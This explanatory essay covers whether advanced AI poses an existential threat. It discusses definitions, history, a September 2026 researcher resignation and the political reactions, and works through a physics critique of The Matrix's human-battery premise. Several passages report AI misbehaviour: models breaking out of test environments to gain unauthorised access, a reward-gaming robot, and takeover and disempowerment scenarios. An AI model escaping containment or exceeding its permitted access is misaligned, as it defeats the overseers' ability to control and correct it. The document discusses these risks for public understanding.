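# Could advanced AI be an existential threat, and how seriously should the possibility be taken?

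## What does it mean to call AI an existential threat?

An existential threat from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI systems kill every human being, or leave humanity permanently unable to shape a good future. Imaginative writers raised the idea long before computers existed, and mathematicians and computer scientists took it up in the 1950s. In 2023 the heads of several leading AI companies signed a one-sentence warning about it, and in September 2026 a researcher's resignation brought the idea to an audience of more than a hundred million. Experts still disagree about how likely such a disaster is and what governments should do about it, partly because people use the same words for different outcomes.

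### Extinction, disempowerment and lesser disasters

Extinction is the easiest outcome to name but slightly harder to define. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), a survey of definitions by the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves, discusses the difficulties. Humanity will die out eventually, if only because the universe will run down, so the concern must be premature extinction. *Homo sapiens* would also disappear if people slowly evolved into another species that lived well, but that would not be terrible. Greaves therefore considers a wider definition, the premature end of intelligent, sentient life that began on Earth. Under that definition, it might not count as a catastrophe if conscious, flourishing machines replaced people entirely. In arguments about AI, "extinction" usually means that all humans are dead, whatever comes after them.

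For example, *TASRA*, a classification of large-scale risks from AI by two Berkeley computer scientists, Critch and Russell (2023), includes a story in which companies automate their management, then their engineering. Eventually, a group of fully automated firms trade mostly with one another and need nothing from people. In the worst ending, these firms use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, and humanity dies out.

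An earlier stage of the same story illustrates disempowerment, in which people survive but lose control over what happens to them and to the world. Goods are cheap and life has improved in almost every country, but nobody can switch the firms off because their facilities are well protected and everyone depends on them for basic needs. Disempowerment may be temporary. In the story's best ending, people manage to shut the firms down, but this causes decades of economic dislocation and possibly famine.

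The term "existential catastrophe" covers human extinction and any equally permanent loss of humanity's ability to shape a good future. In one of Greaves's examples, humanity survives, but an oppressive regime uses advanced technology to take permanent control of the whole world, and most of the people who live afterwards have bad lives.

Harm can be catastrophic without reaching that threshold. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gave an example in September 2026. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI systems might be able to take over the entire internet, doing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage or more, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). People would suffer badly, but they would rebuild.

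The two categories differ more in permanence than in death toll. A nuclear war that killed most of humanity would be an existential catastrophe if advanced civilisation never returned, but not if it recovered after three centuries.

Nobody can tell at the time whether a catastrophe's effects will be permanent. Suppose a world dictatorship takes power, and well-informed observers give it a 90% chance of lasting forever and a 10% chance of collapsing within a generation. If the definition depends on how things turn out, those observers cannot yet tell whether they have lived through an existential catastrophe. Greaves leans towards a definition based on expected value, which is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If life under a permanent dictatorship is worth close to nothing, the takeover has already destroyed about nine tenths of the future's expected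 value, so it counts as an existential catastrophe immediately. Greaves grants that the argument for this definition is not conclusive, but the definition fits the way people have to make decisions, before they know the outcome.

### What kind of AI?

The term AI covers everything from software that schedules lifts to chatbots that write stories and computer code. The worry is about advanced AI, meaning systems that match or exceed skilled people across most work that matters, including planning and research. Companies often call roughly the same thing artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Superintelligence means AI that is far better than the best people at almost every mental task.

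An AI agent is a system that takes many steps on its own to reach a goal. A program that compares flights, books one and rebooks when the airline cancels is an agent, but a chatbot that only lists flights hardly qualifies.

Misaligned AI has goals or behaviour that differ from what its makers intended or what people would want. The roboticist Scott Niekum gave an example in a Michigan Public interview, *Experts issue a dire warning about AI and encourage limits be imposed*. Someone tries to teach a robot to jump by rewarding it for every inch it gets off the ground, and the robot fetches a ladder and climbs it. The robot is neither malicious nor faulty, since it has earned exactly the reward on offer. Niekum worried that a self-driving car or a weapon could follow its objective just as literally. Researchers call the work of preventing such mismatches alignment.

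By late 2026, AI agents often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI has proved mathematical results that people had tried to prove for decades. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, as Huamani (2026) recounted in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*. Amodei has noted that AI plays a growing part in building its own successors. But even the most alarmed researchers describe superintelligence as a future development.

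### Could it, will it, and how much should we care?

People tend to answer these questions in one breath, and they need different kinds of evidence.

Showing that AI *could* cause an existential catastrophe requires describing only one path that is physically possible and that people would try and fail to block. This is a fairly low standard, which a large asteroid also meets.

Whether AI *will* cause an existential catastrophe is a question of probability, and any estimate needs to specify a period, such as this decade, this century or all future time. A vivid scenario is little evidence that a catastrophe is likely, because the scenario may require ten things to go wrong in a row.

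How seriously to take the threat depends on its probability, how bad the outcome would be, and whether any available measure would reduce the risk without too great a sacrifice. Two people might agree that AI could kill everyone, but one puts the chance over the next ten years at 1 in 10 and the other at 1 in 1,000. With about eight billion people alive, the expected number of deaths is 800 million on the first estimate and 8 million on the second. Even the person with the lower estimate has grounds to treat extinction as a serious problem for public policy, provided that something can be done about it.

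Agreement on the probability would not settle the matter either, because philosophers dispute how bad extinction would be. If the world is better the more total welfare there is across everyone who ever lives, then the loss of all future generations would be far worse than the deaths of those alive at the time. Greaves notes that this conclusion is much less clear on "person-affecting" views, which judge outcomes by their effects on particular people. Other philosophers weigh suffering far more heavily than happiness, or count the harm that humans do to other animals, and some of them doubt that early extinction would be bad on balance. Even they would probably want a term for a permanent global tyranny, which is another reason not to define existential catastrophe as extinction alone.

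### From Samuel Butler to the 2023 statement

Critch and Russell trace the worry back to literature. In 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler suggested, in a letter to a New Zealand newspaper, that machines were evolving much as animals had and would one day dominate humans. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", manufactured workers wipe out almost all of humanity.

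The scientists who followed gave reasons. Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, argued in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip human abilities and that people should expect them to take control. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that it would be hard to make sure "the purpose put into the machine" is the purpose people really want, which is the problem of Niekum's ladder. In 1965 I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing during the war, argued that machine abilities could grow quickly. A machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so each generation could build a cleverer one, a process Good called an intelligence explosion. The philosopher Nick Bostrom combined these arguments in *Superintelligence* (2014), which reached a wide readership, including many people in the technology industry. All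 of these arguments were made before there was evidence, because they could not be tested on any machine that existed at the time.

The industry itself endorsed this concern on 30 May 2023, in a 22-word statement that begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) gives the full text, which ranks that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed, as did executives from Microsoft and Google. The announcement *Statement on AI Extinction* noted that nobody signed for Meta. Within days, the American president and the British prime minister agreed to work together on AI safety.

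The sentence drew so many signatures partly because it is short. It expresses great concern about extinction but gives no probability, date, account of how extinction would happen or policy, so people with very different views of the danger could all sign it.

### September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he had resigned. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade ends, and he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to self-improving superintelligence. Coxon was talking about future systems, and Open Magazine's *'AI could kill us all'* made clear that he did not think today's chatbots were about to kill anyone.

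Coxon's former colleague Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. This was Hubinger's own estimate, not an official company figure. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes Hubinger as adding that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Another Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, said that more senior employees tended to be more concerned. The writer Cal Newport found such replies more shocking than the resignation and titled his response *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*.

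Little of this was new. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, counts at least four earlier departures or mass statements over safety since 2023, several by more senior people. Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about a million, while Coxon's drew more than 100 million within days. Lichtenberg attributes much of the difference to timing, since most Americans had turned against new data centres by September. He suggests that an "availability cascade", in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep encountering it, may also have contributed. True warnings can spread this way as easily as false ones, so the size of the audience is not evidence for or against the warning.

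The most common complaint was that Coxon had offered no specifics. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, objected that he had provided no documents, named no project that anyone could shut down and proposed no law. The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz called the post "vagueposting", and Ian Krietzberg of Puck News said that everything Coxon had revealed about the two companies was already public. These are fair criticisms of the post as whistleblowing. Coxon did mention agreements between American labs to pace their work, which he thought had become more feasible, but as The Washington Times (2026) relayed it, he was expressing a hope more than proposing a plan. His central claim, however, was about what AI researchers believe. The testimony of Hubinger and Marks is evidence that researchers hold this belief, but it cannot establish that the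 belief is true.

Some critics suspected that the warnings were a sales pitch, because talk of world-ending power raises a company's valuation and invites rules that only the largest firms can afford to follow. Coxon told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that he quit two months before any of his shares would have vested, which counts against a financial motive in his case. The colleagues who stayed could still have one, although announcing that their employer has no plan for controlling its product would be an unlikely way to promote it.

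Politicians reacted within about two days. Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", while Bernie Sanders, on the left, was already working on a bill to pause AI development. On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling for slower progress, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed greater caution.

President Donald Trump, by contrast, rejected a slowdown on 13 September, while allowing that guardrails could be added (Ingham, 2026, *Trump rejects calls to slow AI as Amodei urges global limits*). The next day, in six social media posts, he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX" and declared that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026) also records his argument that America could not afford to lose an AI race with China. The word "hoax" is a claim about whether AI will destroy humanity, whereas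 the argument about China concerns what to do, and someone who thought the danger entirely real could still make it. Trump also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. That is hard to reconcile with the suspicion that the warnings are a sales pitch, according to which the big companies want regulation because they would profit from it.

Trump's tone had softened by November. When CBS's *60 Minutes* asked him whether the country should accept the risks of AI to stay ahead of China, he said that the dangers were manageable and that "I don't mind guardrails" (Reuters, 2026, *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails*). On 19 November he told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that needed careful management.

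Trump still opposed regulation, though accounts of the scope of his opposition differ. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) reports that he rejects "any form of robust regulation", while Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026) reports opposition to "globalist" regulation. The first version would rule out strict law at home as well as abroad, while the second targets international control and leaves more room for the domestic guardrails he had said he did not mind.

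## Would machines farm people for energy?

In the autumn of 2026, politicians mostly argued about whether AI could wipe people out. In *The Matrix* (1999), a film by Lana and Lilly Wachowski, machines instead win a war against humanity and keep billions of people alive to draw power from their bodies. If that lasted, it would be an existential catastrophe without extinction. The idea also depends on a claim about physics, which a few lines of arithmetic can test.

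### What the film claims

The hero, Neo, is a computer programmer who discovers that his whole life has been a simulation. Morpheus, a rebel captain, explains why. People built AI early in the twenty-first century and ended up at war with it. The machines ran on solar power, so people "scorched the sky" to cut them off from the sun. The machines then turned to human bodies for energy. They now grow people in vast fields of pods, while the simulation, called the Matrix, keeps their minds occupied.

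In Scraps from the Loft's transcript of *The Matrix (1999)*, Morpheus puts the heat that a person's body gives off at more than 25,000 BTUs, and says that its electrical output beats that of a 120-volt battery. Together with "a form of fusion", he says, this met all the machines' energy needs. He adds that he has watched the machines liquefy the dead and feed them intravenously to the living.

The filmmakers described it the same way. In an interview for Probst's magazine article *The Matrix* (1999), published as the film opened, cinematographer Bill Pope spoke of machines using people "as batteries". *Q&A RELOADED* (2003) records a 1999 online chat in which fans asked about the liquefied dead, and the Wachowskis confirmed the detail and called it a statement on recycling.

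The comparison with a 120-volt battery doesn't show how much power a body could supply, because power is voltage multiplied by current. Voltage is only the electrical push behind the current. A spark from a finger to a doorknob involves thousands of volts but carries almost no energy.

The heat figure is more useful. A BTU, or British thermal unit, is the heat that warms a pound of water by one degree Fahrenheit, about 1,055 joules. So 25,000 BTU is about 26 million joules, or 26 megajoules (MJ). Morpheus does not say how long a body takes to produce this heat, and the power depends on the time. If he means every hour, each sleeper gives off more than 7 kilowatts, as much as several electric heaters. If he means every day, the average is about 305 watts (W), and each sleeper needs about 6,300 kilocalories of food a day, roughly what a professional cyclist eats during a mountain stage.

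Real people at rest produce much less heat than Morpheus claims, about 100 W, or the output of one old-fashioned light bulb. WhatCulture's *The Matrix* gives 356 BTU an hour, or about 104 W, so the body would need nearly three days to reach Morpheus's total. The technology blog Dedoimedo (2026) uses the engineers' planning figure of 100 to 120 W.

### A body passes energy on

A human body can convert energy from one form to another, but it can't create energy. A person who eats 2,000 kilocalories a day takes in 8.4 MJ of chemical energy. That averages 97 W over the day, which is why a body gives off about as much heat as a light bulb.

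Cells combine sugar and fat with oxygen and use the energy released to pump blood, send nerve signals and build proteins. Nearly all of that work eventually turns into heat, for example through friction as blood moves through the vessels. Someone lying still in a pod doesn't lift or push anything, so if their weight is steady, the heat leaving their body equals the energy in their food. The machines would get back the same amount of energy they supplied, but in a less useful form.

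In one respect "battery" is a better word than the film's makers perhaps intended. A battery stores energy that somebody else has supplied.

Feeding the dead to the living would supply only about 0.3% of the food the living need, even with a stable population and perfect recycling. A 60-kilogram body might contain about 12 kilograms of fat and 10 of protein, which hold nearly all its chemical energy. Fat releases about 39 MJ per kilogram when it burns and protein about 24, so the whole body holds roughly 700 MJ. Digestion recovers perhaps 640 MJ of that, enough to feed one person for about 76 days, while a 75-year life takes more than 27,000 days of food. With no sunlight, the other 99.7% of the food energy would have to come from some other source.

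### How much useful power could people supply?

Heat is not electricity. To run a computer on body heat, the machines would need a heat engine, a device that takes heat from something warm, turns part of it into useful work and releases the rest into something cooler. The French engineer Sadi Carnot worked out in 1824 that there is a limit to how large that part can be, however good the engine. In modern form, the limit is

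maximum efficiency = 1 − (cold temperature ÷ hot temperature),

with both temperatures in kelvins, which count up from absolute zero. A body at 37°C is at 310 kelvins and a room at 20°C is at 293. The limit is 1 − 293/310, or about 5.5%. By comparison, steam at 600°C in a power station has a limit of about 66%. Body heat is poor fuel because it is barely warmer than its surroundings.

At 5.5% efficiency, a person's 100 W of heat yields at most about 5.5 W of useful power, enough for a small LED bulb. For all 8.2 billion people alive, the total is about 45 gigawatts (GW), or 45 billion watts. Real engines fall short of this limit. Dedoimedo puts the efficiency of those that run on low-temperature heat at about 3%, which would reduce the total to 25 GW. According to the blog, a naked person at rest also needs surroundings of around 27°C. An engine working across the ten-degree gap between the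 body and its surroundings could not exceed 3.2% efficiency even in theory.

Here is how the ideal figure compares with what the world uses. The data-centre entry is the International Energy Agency's estimate of 415 terawatt-hours for 2024, converted to average power. The other entries are round numbers for the mid-2020s.

| Quantity | Average power |
|---|---|
| Body heat from everyone alive | 820 GW |
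| Useful power from that heat, with a perfect engine | 45 GW |
| Electricity used by data centres in 2024 | 47 GW |
| All electricity generated in the world | about 3,500 GW |
| All energy used in the world, including fuel for heating and transport | just under 20,000 GW |

So the whole human race, attached to perfect engines, could just about have powered the data centres of 2024, whose demand has grown since. No power would be left for the pods or the robots that tend them. Forty-five ordinary 1 GW nuclear reactors would supply as much power, and Dedoimedo counts about 430 reactors already operating.

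The scheme would produce more power in the film's world than in a comfortable room, because blotting out the sun would make the planet very cold. If the air outside the pods were at −40°C, the Carnot limit would rise to about 25%, and everyone alive might supply 200 GW. But even a perfect engine with no losses could return only the 820 GW that went in as food, so better engineering could reduce the loss but never produce a net gain.

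Machines would get more energy by burning food than by feeding it to people. A contributor to the Physics Forums thread *Why use humans as batteries in The Matrix* points out that food releases its energy whether it is eaten or burned, and that burning it is quicker. A power station that turns 35% of its fuel's energy into electricity would get nearly 290 GW from the food everyone eats, more than six times what a perfect engine could get from their body heat.

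Prisoners pedalling generators would supply more usable energy than people asleep in pods, but still less than a furnace burning the same food. The programmer David Wheeler (2017), in *Why are Humans used as Batteries (a power source) in the Matrix?*, gives the body's efficiency as about 25%, a figure that fits muscles doing hard exercise. For anyone who insists on using animals, Wheeler suggests cows, because they live on vegetation and do not rebel.

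### From sunlight to electricity

Before the war, the machines ran on sunlight, and people indirectly lived on it too. The two ways of turning that sunlight into electricity are easy to compare.

A square metre of ground in full sun receives about 1,000 W. A crop stores perhaps 1% of the light that reaches it over a season, or 10 W. If people eat the whole crop, their bodies give off 10 W of heat, from which a perfect engine could recover 0.55 W of useful power. An ordinary solar panel on the same ground converts about 20% of the light and delivers 200 W, about 360 times as much.

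These assumptions favour human bodies. People cannot eat stalks and roots, so often only about half the energy a crop stores is edible, and real engines do not reach the Carnot limit. If half the crop is wasted and the engine is 3% efficient, the panel produces more than 1,300 times as much usable energy. Clouds, night and winter reduce the output of both methods, so they make little difference to the comparison.

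Blocking out the sun, as people do in *The Matrix*, would cut off the machines' solar power, but it would also kill the crops. People would have starved before the machines had any reason to farm them.

### What about burning everyone once?

Instead of farming people, the machines might burn them as a one-off store of fuel. At 700 MJ each, 8.2 billion bodies hold about 5.7 billion billion joules. The world uses about 1.7 billion billion joules a day, so burning everyone would meet current energy demand for just over three days. This is an overestimate, because many people are children weighing far less than 60 kilograms, and some of the heat would go into boiling off the water that makes up most of a body.

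One person's 700 MJ is about the energy in 20 litres of petrol, less than half a tank in most family cars. Any machine able to round up all of humanity could get far more fuel from a coal mine with far less effort.

### Attempts to rescue the story

Morpheus also mentions fusion, in which light atomic nuclei join together and release energy. Syfy calls the mention "almost a throwaway", but it undermines his claim that the machines need people for energy. A kilogram of the usual fusion fuel, a mixture of two heavy forms of hydrogen, releases about 340 million MJ, compared with about 16 MJ for a kilogram of sugar. A fusion plant that turned 35% of its heat into electricity would need only about 33 kilograms of fuel a day to match the 45 GW from all of humanity. Human bodies couldn't help start the reaction either, because it requires temperatures of around 100 million degrees.

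The machines would not need fusion. The uranium fuel in an ordinary reactor already releases about 4 million MJ per kilogram, some 250,000 times as much as sugar. The machines could also use heat from underground, since a heat engine would run much better on hot rock than on the warmth of human skin. In the film itself, the last free city lies deep in the Earth because it is still warm there.

Some viewers conclude that Morpheus is wrong. Game Rant argues that no human could know first-hand what the machines were doing, so the battery story may be the rebels' best guess. A mailing-list post, *Re: Matrix*, jokes that Morpheus learned physics at a school inside the Matrix, and that real physics might be quite different if the machines wrote the textbooks. That would rescue the plot, but then we couldn't use the film to predict what AI would do in a world where the textbooks are right.

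#### People as processors

A more promising suggestion is that the machines want human brains for computing. Neil Gaiman used this idea in his short story "Goliath", which was commissioned for the online publicity campaign for *The Matrix*, according to The Independent's *Fragile Things, by Neil Gaiman*. *Matrix Comics*, a summary on the fan site Matrix Resolutions, quotes the narrator describing people as "central processing units or just cheap memory chips" for a computer the size of the world. When a missile kills two hundred thousand people wired together in parallel, the simulated world around the narrator melts away until the machines can switch to a backup.

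Using human brains as computers would break no law of physics, unlike using human bodies as batteries. A brain runs on about 20 W, a fifth of the resting body's total, while a single high-end AI chip draws 700 W or more. The brain can do some complex tasks, such as recognising a face or crossing a crowded room, with very little power. Estimates of how much computing it performs differ by factors of thousands, so nobody can say exactly how its energy efficiency compares with a chip's.

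It is still hard to see why a machine would keep the brain in a living body. The rest of the body uses another 80 W, and each person needs a pod and about two decades to grow up. Nerve cells fire at most a few hundred times a second, while a chip switches billions of times. Nobody can load a new program into a brain overnight or copy a trained brain a thousand times, both of which are routine with AI. The sleeping person's brain is also occupied with a simulated life. Gaiman's narrator says that dreaming takes only a tiny fraction of the brain, but the machines also have to compute the simulated world. That might well take more computing power than the spare brain cells provide.

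A superintelligence might use brain cells for a while if they were the cheapest hardware available. But if some feature of brains makes them efficient, the superintelligence would be well placed to discover that feature and reproduce it in hardware that doesn't need food.

#### A reason other than power

Wheeler accepts that people make terrible generators and looks for another reason the machines might keep them. In the third film, *The Matrix Revolutions* (2003), a program explains that the machines delete any program without a purpose. Wheeler supposes that the machines adopted this law early on, since programs can copy themselves without limit and would otherwise use up every resource. In his account, people had no purpose after the war, so the law required the machines to destroy them. Some machines would have opposed this because some people had surrendered and others may have fought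 on the machines' side.

Wheeler argues that generating power solved the problem because any living person can do it. The arrangement gave every prisoner a purpose, gave the machines that feared people a secure prison, and let the machines that liked people avoid a genocide and perhaps a civil war. Fusion could supply the energy the machines actually needed. Wheeler finds support in a speech by Agent Smith, one of the programs that guard the Matrix, who says the machines designed the first version as a perfect world where nobody suffered. They would have had no obvious reason to attempt this if they wanted only heat from people.

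The mailing-list post suggests a simpler version, in which the Matrix may be a deranged reading of one of Isaac Asimov's laws, the rules in his science fiction that forbid robots to harm people. A machine told to keep humanity alive and safe might put people in pods because pods do that very well. This resembles the robot that climbed a ladder because it was rewarded for height, and it illustrates misaligned AI better than the battery speech does.

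Both explanations work because neither relies on people being a source of energy. The pods make sense if the machines, or enough of them, already have some reason to preserve human life, whether from sympathy, law or a badly worded instruction. Whether they have such a reason depends on what their makers managed to build into them.

### Would machines need people at all?

People occasionally raise the battery idea seriously. In October 2024, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people worry about AI risk, asked how a misaligned superintelligence could turn people into usable energy within the known laws of physics. The user recalled reading the idea in the work of one or more AI safety philosophers but could not remember which (Caruso, 2024, *How might a misaligned Artificial Superintelligence break up a human being*). The question ended up with a score of minus five.

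The question drew two answers. One user said this was not the central threat and pointed anyone who wanted a mechanism to the Krebs cycle, part of the chemistry by which cells extract energy from food. The other, titotal, thought Caruso had mixed up AI safety with the plot of *The Matrix*. Titotal explained that people who fear AI do say it might use us for our atoms, but they mean a machine that consumes all the matter on Earth, human or not, for some purpose of its own. Titotal found that idea "kinda dumb" too, though people take it more seriously.

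Caruso had asked specifically about "electromagnetic energy", and a human body could in theory release a great deal of it. By Einstein's equation E = mc², turning 60 kilograms of any matter, whether a human body or gravel, entirely into radiation would release about 5.4 billion billion joules, almost as much as burning every person on Earth. But the known way to convert matter completely is to combine it with an equal mass of antimatter, and making that antimatter would take at least as much energy as the body released.

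In every version of the scheme, the machines could get whatever fuel or raw material a human body provides more easily elsewhere, so they would have no reason to seek out people in particular. Whether they would spare people who happened to be in the way depends instead on whether they cared about them.

People might still be worth keeping for what they produce. *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) uses a simple economic model to argue that a superintelligence seeking to enrich itself would often stop short of taking everything. If several such systems competed and people could flee from one to another, each would have to treat people well enough to keep them. If a single system ruled everyone, it would have a stake in all future human output, much as a king who expects a long reign gains more from taxing farmers than from burning their fields.

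This argument holds as long as people's labour is worth more than the land and sunlight they use. By a rough calculation, the sunlight that grows one person's 100 W of food, at 1% efficiency, could produce about 2,000 W of electricity from solar panels. At 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, that electricity is worth a little under $900 a year. Average economic output per person is now well over $10,000 a year, so a purely selfish ruler would gain by keeping people fed and at work. If machines did the same work for less, the price of human labour might fall below the value of the land and sunlight that people use, and Thompson's ruler would then lose its motive for restraint.

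*The Matrix* avoids this possibility by making people indispensable. Its machines are cruel, but they feed and protect their prisoners, and when people rejected the perfect simulation, the machines built another one. They do all this because they need people's energy, a need that physics rules out. A person in a pod would supply about 5 W, using sunlight that could have supplied 2,000 W. AI systems do depend on people today, but they need them to build chips and keep power stations running. If machines learned to do that work themselves, they would have no need to farm anyone, and people would have lost one of the best practical reasons for a machine to keep them alive.

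## Does the science-fiction picture distort judgement of the danger?

*The Matrix* can mislead people about AI in opposite directions, even though its premise that machines could use humans as batteries is physically unworkable. Some people find machines enslaving humanity plausible because they have seen it on screen. Others dismiss any warning about AI because it sounds like a film plot.

### Treating a film as evidence

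More than half the time when Eliezer Yudkowsky tried to explain advanced AI, his listeners first brought up the *Terminator* films, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots. Yudkowsky was one of the first people to argue at length that AI could kill everyone. His essay *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007) objects that people treat such stories as evidence even though hardly anyone believes them literally. People did not hide in fallout shelters on 29 August 1997, the date of the nuclear war in the *Terminator* story, yet they would ask whether building a clever AI hadn't led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*, as if the war had happened on a planet much like Earth. Yudkowsky had made the same mistake. When someone cited a character in a Vernor Vinge novel as evidence about brain implants, he protested that the character had lost most of his hardware, and only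 then remembered that the character was fictional.

A storyteller has to pick one future and fill in the details, while a forecaster can spread probability over many. Each added detail makes the story more vivid but less likely. In *The Matrix*, people build AI at least as capable as themselves, fight a war with it, darken the sky and lose, and the machines then keep their prisoners alive and put them in a simulation. If each of those six steps had a one in three chance given the steps before it, the whole story would have a 1 in 729 chance.

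Yudkowsky makes the point more dramatically by calling the film's capsules a "100-bit proposition". The figure of 100 is rhetorical, since nobody could measure it. One bit of evidence doubles the odds in favour of a claim. If the odds start at 1 to 2¹⁰⁰, roughly 1 in 10³⁰, then 98 bits of evidence raise them to 1 to 4, and only nine more raise them to 128 to 1. Nearly all the evidence is needed just to make the scenario worth discussing, and anyone who starts by asking whether *The Matrix* will come true has skipped that step.

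AI could go wrong in countless ways that nobody has filmed, so the improbability of a film's plot doesn't make catastrophe improbable. Fiction may even make the danger look smaller. Yudkowsky quotes Nick Bostrom's remark that a film in which humanity suddenly goes extinct, without warning, wouldn't be much fun to watch. Audiences want a contest, so screenwriters give the human characters a visible enemy and a fair chance of beating it.

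It is less clear how far films shift people's estimates. Yudkowsky relied partly on research into priming, in which a glimpse of a single word supposedly changes later judgements, and psychologists have since failed to reproduce several well-known priming results. The logical point doesn't depend on that research, and it also applies to researchers' own scenarios. One expert interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022) said that books by Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark contain "wonderful stories", which make extinction easy to talk about without showing that it is the greatest risk. Yudkowsky's image of a superintelligence snapping its "nanotechnological fingers" is also vivid.

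### Dismissing a danger because films have shown it

The existence of films about killer robots should not change anyone's estimate of the danger from AI. Studios make them because audiences pay to see them, and would do so whether or not real AI was dangerous. A danger can also appear in fiction and later become real. H. G. Wells wrote about a Martian invasion in 1898, which never happened, and about "atomic bombs" in 1914, which were later built. A reader who had dismissed both as fiction would have been badly wrong about the bombs.

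Marc Andreessen, who co-founded a venture capital firm that invests in AI, encourages the opposite conclusion. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), he says AI is not killer software that will "spring to life" and murder everyone, "like you see in the movies". He traces the fear back through *Frankenstein* to the myth of Prometheus. But an idea's age is weak evidence of whether it is true, and Andreessen concedes that a moral panic may inflate a legitimate concern. He also offers arguments that do not depend on the films.

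### Is the extinction argument unscientific?

The safety of an AI system depends on which results it steers towards, and it can steer towards them without wanting anything in the human sense. A chess program isn't alive, but it reliably takes an undefended queen. Andreessen calls the fear of AI a "category error" on the grounds that AI is mathematics and code and has no more desires than a toaster, but a system without desires could still be dangerous.

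His more serious charge is that nobody can test the claim. He asks "What is the testable hypothesis?" and how anyone would know that the danger zone was near. He is partly right, because nobody can ever refute a prediction that AI will one day kill everyone if it has no date.

Putting a date on a forecast of extinction helps us test it only when the forecast is confident. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of extinction within ten years at 95% and another puts it at 0.1%. If humanity survives those ten years, the first will have given that outcome a 5% chance and the second 99.9%, so the evidence will favour the second by about 20 to 1. If the first had said 10%, close to the estimate that Evan Hubinger of Anthropic gave in September 2026, the evidence would favour the second by only 1.11 to 1, which would barely help us judge between them.

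Researchers can, however, test the case for extinction risk without waiting for a disaster. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025), a critique of recent extinction claims, describes that case as a chain from an intelligence explosion through superintelligence to lethal misalignment. Researchers can look for signs of each link, for instance by measuring how much AI speeds up AI research or checking whether training produces the behaviour its designers wanted. Nuclear engineers similarly test valves and pumps without waiting for a meltdown. Andreessen's assurance that people control AI is also testable, and the models that broke out of their test environments in the summer of 2026 count against it.

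In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to extract the premises behind 209 conclusions about existential risk on the Lex Fridman podcast, where AI researchers and executives are frequent guests. Optimists and pessimists differed mostly over forecasts and causes, whereas one might expect them to differ mainly over values if the fear of AI were closer to a religion than a hypothesis. Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, both treated extinction as unacceptable and agreed about the current state of the technology. They disagreed about two factual questions, how fast AI would improve and whether people could recover from its failures. Podcast guests are not a representative sample, and Koçak and colleagues do not judge whose premises are true. They also note that an earlier project brought opposing experts together for months and produced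 little agreement.

Andreessen also sees a contradiction in warning about AI while building and funding it, as some of the worriers do. "Watch their actions, not their words", he advises. This is a fair reason to doubt their sincerity, but their arguments could be sound even if they are insincere. Someone who expects a rival to build dangerous AI anyway might also honestly think it better to build it first and more carefully. The objection doesn't apply to Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 so that he could criticise the industry freely, or to Jacob Coxon.

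In his annotations to the essay, the writer Alan Jacobs argued that Andreessen contradicts himself too, by promising AI tutors that are "infinitely patient, infinitely compassionate" and then insisting a few pages later that AI is only code. Jacobs also asked whether anyone had ever *correctly* predicted that a technology would turn out badly, and where such people appear in the archive of past panics that Andreessen recommends. Because the archive collects false alarms, it can't show how often such warnings are wrong.

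### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Other critics say that talk of extinction takes attention away from the damage AI is already doing. In 2023 the journal *Nature* published an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The AI researcher Timnit Gebru called the extinction narrative a diversion by people who had invested heavily in AI companies.

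Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) set out the complaint as a formal argument in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. The premises are that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws for AI that does not exist yet. The conclusion is that such talk distracts from real harms today.

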